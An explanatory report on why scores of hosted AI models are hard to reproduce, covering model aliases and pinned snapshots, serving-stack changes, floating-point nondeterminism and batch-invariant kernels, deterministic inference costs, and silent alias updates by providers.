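# Measuring hosted AI models that change: version updates, nondeterminism and silent API changes

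## What is being measured when a hosted model is tested

A hosted AI model is a language model that a company runs on computers it controls and that other people use over the internet. Some use it through a chat application, and others write programs that exchange text with it through an API (application programming interface). Users have a name for the model and a connection to it, but no copy of it.

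Companies, academics and government institutes test hosted models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each test covers a chain of components controlled by several people, and much of that chain can change while the model's name stays the same. Buyers, safety assessors and regulators still treat the resulting percentage as a fact about the model itself.

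### From the request to the answer

When a customer's program sends a question, the request names a model and goes to an endpoint, the address at which one provider serves one named model. The name should refer to a particular set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a snapshot, or checkpoint. A pinned name always refers to the same snapshot, whereas the provider can point an alias to a newer snapshot without any change to the customer's program.

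A customer cannot tell whether a model name is pinned by looking at it. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned although it carries no date, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. At OpenAI, gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company repeatedly moved another alias, chat-latest, to new snapshots between May and August 2026. Customers can learn of such a move by reading the changelog, but their requests look the same before and after it.

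A router then decides which machines will handle the request. The provider controls the router, and users do not normally see its choices. Many customers also go through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which gives access to more than 60 providers and 500 models, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Where a developer has published a model's weights, several companies may serve it under the same name, so users cannot tell from the name alone which company handled their request.

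Safety classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden content, check the question and often the answer too. They can block a flagged request, though some services instead use a fallback, passing the request to a different, usually weaker, model. The provider can retune these classifiers at any time. Users see an outright refusal but not the threshold behind it, and would notice a change only if it affected how one of their own requests was handled.

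The weights also process text that the user did not write, such as a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. In a chat application, the provider writes the system prompt and usually doesn't show it to users, while API customers commonly write their own. Editing it can change the answers even when the weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X encountered a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

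Only at this point do the weights do their work. Software first cuts all the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, the weights yield one raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

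$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls random choice among the possible next tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order (with a score of 2.5), escalate (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so the agent will look up the order in roughly two runs out of three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of that option to 86.9%, and raising it to 2 cuts the probability to 45.3%. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so programs take the most probable token instead. Users can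 often set the temperature. If they don't, the provider's or the software's default applies.

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1. For the first option above it is about −0.45, and values closer to zero mean a more probable token. Logprobs can reveal changes that don't affect the visible text. If a change lowered the first score from 2.5 to 2.4, the agent at temperature zero would still look up the order, but the logprob would fall to −0.49. Not every service returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens.

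All this arithmetic runs on the serving stack, which consists of hardware, numerical code, sampling code and load balancing. The provider maintains the stack and can replace any part of it. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. Customers could notice the extra speed, but they cannot inspect the numerical code. Small differences in that code alter the scores slightly, which is one reason identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero.

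Anthropic guarantees that the weights for each model ID stay fixed, but it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It advises customers who see a previously stable model behave differently to suspect an infrastructure update first. A pinned model name therefore doesn't identify everything that shaped an answer, even when the provider keeps its promise.

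The last component is the harness, the software around the others that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and default settings. For agents (systems that act as well as write), the harness also runs a loop in which it reads the model's output as an action, such as a search or a file edit, carries it out and feeds the result back as new text. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a one-token difference can in this way lead to a different action, and then to a different course for the whole task. Customers or testers who write the harness know when it changes, but people who use a provider's ready-made coding tool depend on the provider to tell them.

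### Repeatability and reproducibility

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines repeatability and reproducibility, two standard ideas for judging whether a result will hold up. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* calls for repeated measurements on the same or similar objects over a short period, with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. For reproducibility, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and a specification should state what changed and what did not, as far as practical. For example, weighing a steel block ten times in one morning on the same scale tests repeatability, while having laboratories in other cities weigh it tests reproducibility.

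Both definitions contain the words "the same or similar objects". This condition is easy to check for a steel block, which has a serial number and does not change in transit. For a hosted model, checking it is most of the difficulty. If one laboratory gets 70% in March and another gets 64% in June, the cause may be chance, the second laboratory's prompt, the provider's numerical code, or new weights. Unless both laboratories can establish what they tested, they cannot attribute the six-point difference to any of these. Matching scores would not show that they tested the same model either, because two different snapshots can both score 70%.

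Repeatability is defined over a short period to exclude drift, but it is hard to say how short that period must be when a provider can update its service during a test. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists among the tasks of such a theory a standard way to identify the "AI stack" and methods for reasoning about how AI varies over time. It seems right to put identification first, because describing how a system has varied requires some way to know that it is the same system.

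### What "model X scored 70%" leaves out

If a report consisted only of that sentence, a second laboratory would have to ask for at least the following before it could repeat the test.

- **The test.** The report needs the benchmark, its version and the questions actually used. OpenAI, for instance, ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested two of its models, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*.
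- **The model.** "Model X" should become an exact identifier, with a note of whether it is pinned, which provider served it and on what dates. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, who gathered about 100,000 published results, give gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4 as labels that different sources may use for one model. For an alias, the date is the only clue to the snapshot.
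- **The prompt and settings.** Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Each used different wording, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The second laboratory also needs the limit on answer length and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much working a model does before it answers.
- **The serving software.** Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran published weights on six programs with the prompts, settings and hardware held constant. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems under one program and 61.9% under another. A larger model moved by less than a tenth of a point on the same problems, so nobody can apply a standard correction.
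- **The harness and its computers.** On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking from a change of harness alone. Even with the harness constant, the experiments in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* produced a gap of 6 percentage points on another coding benchmark between the tightest and the most generous limits on computing resources.
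- **The safeguards.** The laboratory should state whether filters and refusals were active, and whether it tried to get round them.
- **The scoring and the number of runs.** If failed requests count as wrong answers, a model that gets 78% of questions right will score about 70% on a connection that loses one request in ten. Chance matters too. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

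Guidance for testers now covers most of this list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint document from governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers keep full logs along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. Practice is well behind this guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

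Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one field from a minimal set needed for a rerun, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. These figures describe public records, and some laboratories may keep better notes privately. But the minimal set is a lenient standard. For ordinary benchmarks it consists of the temperature and the limit on answer length, and leaves out the hardware. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a much smaller audit, found that papers commonly gave the temperature but usually omitted the inference engine (the program that runs the weights) and the date of the run.

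With complete notes, the second laboratory could copy the prompt, the settings and the test code, but it still could not reinstall the provider's filters, router and numerical code as they were on the day of the original test. In most cases, the first laboratory never knew what these were. In discussing its own tests, Anthropic describes a related disadvantage for outside testers, who cannot easily reserve hardware, as a provider can, to shield tests from variations in traffic.

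### Capability of the weights and behaviour of the service

A laboratory also has to decide whether to measure the best performance the weights can produce or what the deployed service does for a user. The right settings depend on this choice, and a single test run seldom measures both.

Testers try to bring out a model's best performance when they want to find the most that its weights can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term capability elicitation for experiments of this kind, in which testers rewrite prompts, adjust the reasoning effort and record whether safeguards were on or off. When Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, it likewise takes each model's highest score across settings and providers to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. If a provider truncates answers, testers with this aim treat that as an obstacle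 and look for a better provider. Their result is a lower bound on what the weights can do, because a better prompt or harness might have extracted more.

A test of the service measures what users receive, so it keeps the filters on, uses the usual system prompt and defaults, and sends requests to the endpoint that real users reach. If the provider truncates answers, they are scored as truncated. Taking the best result from several providers would make no sense here, because users don't get the best of several providers' answers.

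Refusals can make a hosted service score much lower than the model behind it. Suppose a model could answer 90 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, and the filters block 20 of those 90. A capability test with the filters off gives 90%, and a test of the public service gives 70%. Someone who stole the weights could get all 90 correct answers, while an ordinary customer could get only 70. If the filters were left on during the capability test, each blocked answer would be missing data, but in a test of the service the blocks are the most important result.

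The two figures also go out of date for different reasons. If the provider loosens its filters the following week, the 70% no longer describes the service, but the 90% still holds for the weights. New weights under the same name would put both in doubt. Reports should therefore identify the snapshot for a capability score, and the endpoint, its filters and defaults, and the period covered for a service score.

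## Why identical requests get different answers at temperature zero

The same model weights often produce different answers to the same request at temperature zero, even though that setting rules out random choice. The differences come from rounding in the arithmetic and from the way a busy server groups requests. Anyone who wants to show that a provider has changed a model therefore needs to know how much the unchanged model's answers vary.

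### How rounding changes a word

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of that AI company, explains the problem with an imaginary format of three decimal digits. The numbers 1,230 and 23.4 both fit, but their sum, 1,253.4, needs five digits, so the computer keeps 1,250 and drops the rest. Since every addition can lose something in this way, the order of the additions matters. In the number format that ordinary programs use,

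$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is too small to change 10<sup>20</sup>, so it is lost to rounding before the subtraction. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Order also matters with less extreme numbers. He added four numbers between 10<sup>−10</sup> and 1 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although exact arithmetic always gives zero.

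Language models usually run in much coarser formats. The common one, BF16, uses 16 bits per number, and only seven of them store the binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1 and 2, the values it can represent are 1/128, or about 0.008, apart. In the same range, the steps are about 0.001 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and about 0.0000001 in the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. If the 1 is added second, each small number is less than half a step, so the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result. The steps also widen as numbers grow, and between 16 and 32 a BF16 step is 1/8.

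The score of each candidate token is computed from very many such sums, so it carries a small error that depends on their order. This error usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two answers to the same question diverged at temperature zero. In the first answer, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". The probabilities in the first answer imply a difference of 0.125 between the raw scores. That is one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, so a single unit of rounding may have been enough to change the word.

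The softmax formula explains why rounding matters mainly at near-ties. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, reduce it to two candidates, where the probability of the first depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

If rounding raises that difference by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while one of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues tested this by running questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times each, alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of chip. The raw scores varied by similar amounts for all tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only for tokens with roughly a 20% to 80% chance. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip.

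Fu and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the ten leading candidate tokens at every position, and about 90% of those probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs. Most of these candidates have almost no chance of selection, so the figure is a poor guide to stability at the positions where a model has a real choice of words. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could use a single run to estimate how exposed an answer is to this variation, by counting the tokens that fall in the uncertain range. On a hosted service, this would require logprobs.

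Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured how quickly two answers then diverge. The researchers ran 350 chat requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with published weights, ran them again under normal server traffic, and compared the first 512 tokens. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first mismatch, and some answers matched throughout. In most answers, a second mismatch followed the first almost immediately. Longer answers give more chances for a first mismatch, so reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens of working, are at particular risk.

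### Why server load matters more than thread order

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, but it does not explain why the order should change between two identical requests. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation, which He quotes as a view that needs correcting. In this explanation, the order changes because a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, works on many threads at once. If the threads finish in an unpredictable order, the software might add up their results in an unpredictable order too.

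He's first piece of evidence is a short program that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The calculation uses floating-point arithmetic and runs heavily in parallel, yet the results are identical to the last bit. The order in which threads finish would affect the result only if each thread added its output to a shared total as soon as it was ready, an operation called an atomic add. Programmers have mostly found fast ways to avoid atomic adds, and the computation that produces a model's next token normally contains none. A server that received the same requests in the same groups twice would return exactly the same answers.

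Users control only their own requests, but for efficiency a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The numerical routines that process the batch, called kernels, handle large and small batches differently. A GPU has roughly a hundred cores (114 on the cards that Gond and colleagues used). With several hundred rows of numbers to add up, the software can give each core whole rows, which the core adds from beginning to end. With only a few rows, most cores would be idle, so the software splits each row into pieces, has several cores add the pieces, and combines the partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

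He demonstrates the effect by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ, although each is the same on every run. The kernel is repeatable but lacks batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests the server processes with it. For the user, other people's traffic is therefore a source of randomness.

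On this basis, He concludes that varying batch size is the primary reason nearly all endpoints give varying answers at temperature zero, and expects the same on other kinds of processor. The experiments used open-source serving software, so extending the conclusion to closed commercial services is an inference, though a plausible one because those services also have to batch requests to keep costs down. Answers can also vary because servers split long prompts into chunks and reuse stored results from earlier prompts with the same beginning, both of which can change the order of addition. Different chips and software versions can also round differently, so a request may get a different answer if the router sends it to another type of machine.

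Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with published weights, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

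The experiment counted any difference in wording, and both birthplaces are correct, so it doesn't measure accuracy. It also used only one prompt. LMSYS, which announced a deterministic mode for the open-source serving program SGLang, tested a smaller model in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and got between one and 18 distinct answers in 50 trials, depending on the prompt and the numerical code. Still, the most common answer in He's experiment appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching exactly. A customer who got different long answers from that server in March and April would have learned almost nothing about whether the model had changed.

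### How much of this reaches a score

Most changes in wording don't change the final answer to a benchmark question, so scores vary much less than texts do. Yuan and colleagues give the most detailed measurements, in work later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, at temperature zero under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

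| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

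The largest variation Yuan and colleagues report, "up to 9%", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was wider. It comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. On three sets of programming problems, none of the four models had a standard deviation above 2.4 points in BF16. Hardware differences alone could therefore explain a gap of one or two points between two laboratories on a benchmark with several hundred questions, and even a ten-point gap for a reasoning model on a benchmark with 30.

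Answer length varied far more. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the number of tokens for the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 across configurations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was about 210, though its length limit was also much lower. Since customers usually pay by the token, two correct measurements of a reasoning model's cost per problem could differ substantially.

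These numbers come from tests that deliberately changed the hardware and batch size, which is closer to comparing two laboratories than to one customer repeating a request an hour later. A hosted service may switch between some of these configurations without telling its customers, but nobody outside can tell which. The largest models tested also had only 8 billion parameters. Other work points to larger effects. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that task accuracy varied by more than ten percent in earlier repeated runs at temperature zero by Berk Atil and colleagues.

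When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ran in BF16 on MATH500, 99.6% of its answers differed somewhere between configurations, but its accuracy varied by about one point. With FP32, the share of differing answers fell to 2.2% according to the paper's main text, or 5.8% according to its appendix. A stable accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that a model's individual answers don't change.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) show the same thing in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* with multiple-choice questions, where wording plays no part. They put each question to a model ten times and counted it as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same letter. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.5% on a general-knowledge test, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across ten complete runs, but only 79% of the questions got consistent answers. At a temperature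 of 1, the score was still 61.6%, but the consistent share fell to 50%. Questions that switched from right to wrong between runs were balanced by others that switched from wrong to right. Models of about 50 to 80 billion parameters were much more consistent, with 87% to 99% of questions meeting the threshold.

Pinhanez and colleagues never set the temperature to zero, so most of their variation comes from deliberate sampling, and it would be a mistake to cite their figures as the effect of rounding. But at temperature zero too, a benchmark score can stay the same while individual answers change. A stable score is therefore little reassurance to a customer who depends on one particular answer, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy.

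Rounding can also affect sampled answers by shifting the probabilities from which the software draws. Yuan and colleagues tested this at a temperature of 0.7 by averaging many runs for each of six configurations. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute the spread largely to limited precision. This seems too strong, because once rounding has made two runs diverge, each average also contains ordinary sampling error. With 64 runs, the spread was larger in FP32, at 0.7 points, than in BF16, which would be odd if precision were the main cause. It is clearer that averaging over more runs reduced the differences, whatever their cause.

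The two studies that varied batch size found opposite effects. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found that they varied more in smaller ones. They measured different things, since Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one GPU while Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size. Until someone reconciles the results, testers have no good reason to prefer a particular batch size for stability.

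### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, but that gives up the main source of a server's efficiency. The alternative that He proposes is to keep batching and rewrite the kernels so that they always add in the same order. Three operations in a typical model involve long sums and need rewritten kernels: normalisation (rescaling a row of numbers), matrix multiplication, and attention (combining information from earlier tokens).

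For matrix multiplication, the solution is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, even when another way would be faster. Attention is harder because the sum runs over all the earlier text, and a long text has to be split between cores. Standard software chooses a number of pieces and divides the text evenly, so 1,000 stored items might become four pieces of 250, and the boundaries move when the number of pieces changes. The solution here is to keep the size of each piece constant instead. The same 1,000 items then become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, wherever the work happens and however busy the server is.

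The measured slowdown from deterministic software varies widely with the test. In He's test of 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU, ordinary software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42. LMSYS calculated the last result as a 61.5% increase in running time and compared it with an average increase of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic version, which is built on the same kernels. LMSYS used a different workload, 256 requests with answers of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so the two percentages alone do not show how much the software improved. Its average also covers only two of the three attention programs it tested. With the third, the increase was between 45% and 55%.

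Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens a server handles per second, by 24% to 36% on bulk jobs. A 34% increase in running time is equivalent to a throughput loss of about 26%, so the two sets of results agree reasonably well. The loss was greater in a mixed-traffic test. A server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to 415. Under heavy traffic, the median wait for a complete answer rose from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds.

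Two open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer the feature, but operators have to switch it on. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists support for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei hardware. Its examples include a mixture-of-experts model, a design that the 2025 version could not handle. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described its mode as a beta in late 2026. The mode supports NVIDIA chips back to the A100 generation, whereas it earlier required the H100 or newer, and vLLM's developers have checked it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3.

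Turning on batch-invariant mode does not guarantee identical outputs. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first implementation on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by a developer writing as monishver11, describes a later test that should have produced identical outputs in this mode but failed intermittently on one type of GPU. Testers who rely on repeatability should check it on their own hardware, for example with SGLang's test, which sends the same prompts in varying batches and counts the distinct answers.

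Higher precision works differently. It leaves the order of addition free to change but makes the consequences so small that they seldom alter a token. Its advantage is that it also helps across different chips, as the FP32 columns in the table show, whereas batch-invariant kernels promise identical results only on the same hardware and software. Yuan and colleagues put the price of full FP32 at twice the memory and twice the running time of BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time for the calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Neither version gives a guarantee, and a laboratory that tests in FP32 is running slightly different arithmetic from a service that uses BF16. (Mixed precision on Google's chips has also caused an outright serving fault,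 which is a separate matter from ordinary rounding.)

LLM-42, the system of Gond and colleagues, accepts that fast arithmetic will sometimes produce a wrong token and corrects it afterwards. It relies on the fact that most kernels always add in the same order when the total amount of input is the same. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Decode.** The server generates a short run of tokens in the ordinary way, batched with whatever other traffic is present. Suppose the first token is already settled and the server adds three more.
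2. **Verify.** The server feeds all four tokens through the same weights again in a block of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. This pass yields a reference version of the three new tokens and one further token. It is cheap, because the hardware can process known tokens in parallel.
3. **Roll back.** If all three tokens match the reference, the server keeps them and the further one. If only the first matches, the server keeps that one, takes the reference version of the second, discards the rest and starts generating again from there.

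The server also replaces the intermediate results it has stored for these tokens with those from the verifying pass, so that old rounding errors don't affect later tokens. Every pass settles at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. When one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below ordinary running. When every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. Gond and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so the slowdown for the largest models is unknown.

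The design would suit hosted services because customers request repeatability with a setting on each request, so a provider could offer it to testers without slowing the service for everyone else. Gond and colleagues name evaluation runs and safety audits among the uses that need repeatability.

### Whether one repeatable answer is desirable

Joshi and colleagues think the effort to remove variation is largely misguided. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and that a person who sees only one answer per question learns little about that distribution. Their argument is strongest for safety. Suppose that at the temperature users normally get, a model refuses a dangerous request 98 times in 100 and complies twice. At temperature zero it may refuse every time, so a deterministic test could repeat the request 1,000 times and never show that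 the model sometimes complies.

They separate three kinds of stability that a tester might want. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical to the last bit. Distributional reproducibility means different outputs keep the same frequencies, even though single outputs vary. Semantic stability means the meaning or the task result stays the same, even if the wording changes. They think deployed systems should aim for the last two and reserve bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

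Their experiments support this position less than they claim. One experiment tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks and measured how much of their accuracy they kept on reworded versions. Claude kept 79% to 82% with a single answer at temperature zero, and 85% to 91% with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. For reasons unrelated to determinism, a vote among ten answers has an advantage over one answer. More importantly, the experiment compares temperature zero with sampling, and both could run with or without He's kernels. Those kernels remove the effect of other users' traffic at any temperature.

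SGLang's deterministic mode can produce a range of answers to the same request while keeping each one repeatable. Above temperature zero, the software adds random noise to the token scores and picks the token with the highest result. It computes that noise from a seed, a number supplied with the request. Answers vary with the seed, but repeating a request with the same seed always gives the same answer. A tester could send a dangerous request with seeds 1 to 1,000, count how often the model complied, and give the list to a second laboratory, which could reproduce each answer on the same hardware and software.

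One reply to Joshi and colleagues is therefore that determinism and repeated sampling serve different purposes. Determinism helps to establish whether two systems are the same, and some methods of proving a model's identity rely on recomputing a recorded answer. If a set-up is known to be repeatable, a single changed token proves that something in it has changed, but not whether that was the weights, the chip or a kernel. Repeated sampling estimates how often a system does something, which can't be determined from a single answer.

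The reply holds for a laboratory that runs the weights itself. It describes what users receive less well, because most users are served by ordinary kernels. In He's experiment, eight answers in 1,000 gave the birthplace as "New York City", and a tester with batch-invariant kernels would have seen only one version. The difference was harmless there, but in another case the rare version could be a wrong dose or a faulty command. Estimating what users receive requires repeated requests to the real service, even at temperature zero, preferably at both busy and quiet times. Joshi and colleagues also fairly point out that if a provider gave everyone repeatable answers, an attacker who found a prompt that defeated the safeguards could count on it working every time.

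Customers of hosted models can seldom choose a deterministic server. Hydari and Iqbal write that in managed services a seed usually cannot remove variation caused by batching and numerical code, and Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results. Outsiders who want to know whether a model has changed must therefore sample repeatedly and compare two collections of answers, whereas a single pair would be enough on a deterministic server.

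## Model updates behind an unchanged name

Besides the accidental changes caused by rounding and server load, a model's answers change when providers deliberately put new weights behind a name that customers already use. Providers usually announce these replacements, but a tester who recorded only the name may be unable to tell later which weights produced a score.

### How an alias moves

For each request that uses an alias, the provider's software looks up which snapshot the alias currently stands for, so the provider can update the model by assigning the alias to a different snapshot.

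On January 13, 2026, as one of several edits, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, for a voice model, from a snapshot dated October 6, 2025 to one dated December 15. OpenAI published both snapshot names, so customers could still request the earlier one directly. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum compares the alias with the October snapshot and reports a regression in voice agents that speak languages other than English. This is a single complaint rather than a measurement, but anyone could have checked it while both snapshots were available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the October snapshot shut down on July 23, 2026, which made the comparison impossible.

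OpenAI's aliases for chat models give testers less information. On February 10, 2026, the company pointed gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the model then used in ChatGPT, and its changelog did not name the version being replaced. That day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes answers that are more measured in tone and more reliably put the important information first, but it includes no test results. A laboratory that had tested the alias on February 9 had no published name it could use to request the same weights two days later. OpenAI updated gpt-5.3-chat-latest in the same way on March 16 and shut down both aliases in August.

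In *Feature Request*, a forum post about the chat version of GPT-5, the writer accepts that OpenAI's built-in instructions may stay secret and asks only for a dated snapshot "whose behavior won't change out from under published results". OpenAI instead introduced a more general alias, chat-latest, which it last repointed on October 7, 2026. In June, OpenAI described chat-latest as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. Neither the model family behind the alias nor OpenAI's description of it is therefore fixed.

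Other developers also change the model behind an unchanged name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine developers and found that only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias stands for. Google's rule is that its auto-updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable version, and Anthropic's aliases also move over time. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A score reported for "deepseek-chat" without a date could come from any of those releases.

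Even specialists can mistake a fixed model name for an alias. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but explain elsewhere that Anthropic's names have been fixed since version 4.6. The second statement is correct under Anthropic's policy.

### What a dated snapshot promises

OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-5 lists the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. On it, OpenAI tells customers that they can lock in a snapshot "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". This promise is broader than Anthropic's, which covers only the weights. It can't be true of every answer, since fixed weights on a busy server give varying answers even at temperature zero. A reasonable reading is that OpenAI will not replace the weights and will try to keep everything else from making a noticeable difference.

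OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-5.6 Sol* make the same promise, but each page lists only one, undated name. Under Anthropic's convention an undated name can be fixed, whereas OpenAI has often used undated names as aliases, and neither page explains whether its name is fixed or an alias. Until OpenAI clarifies this, testers should treat gpt-6-astra as a name that could later refer to a different model, and record the dates of their runs.

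Snapshots also expire. The two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023 stayed available for more than three years. The first GPT-5 snapshot is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. The October voice snapshot lasted less than 10 months.

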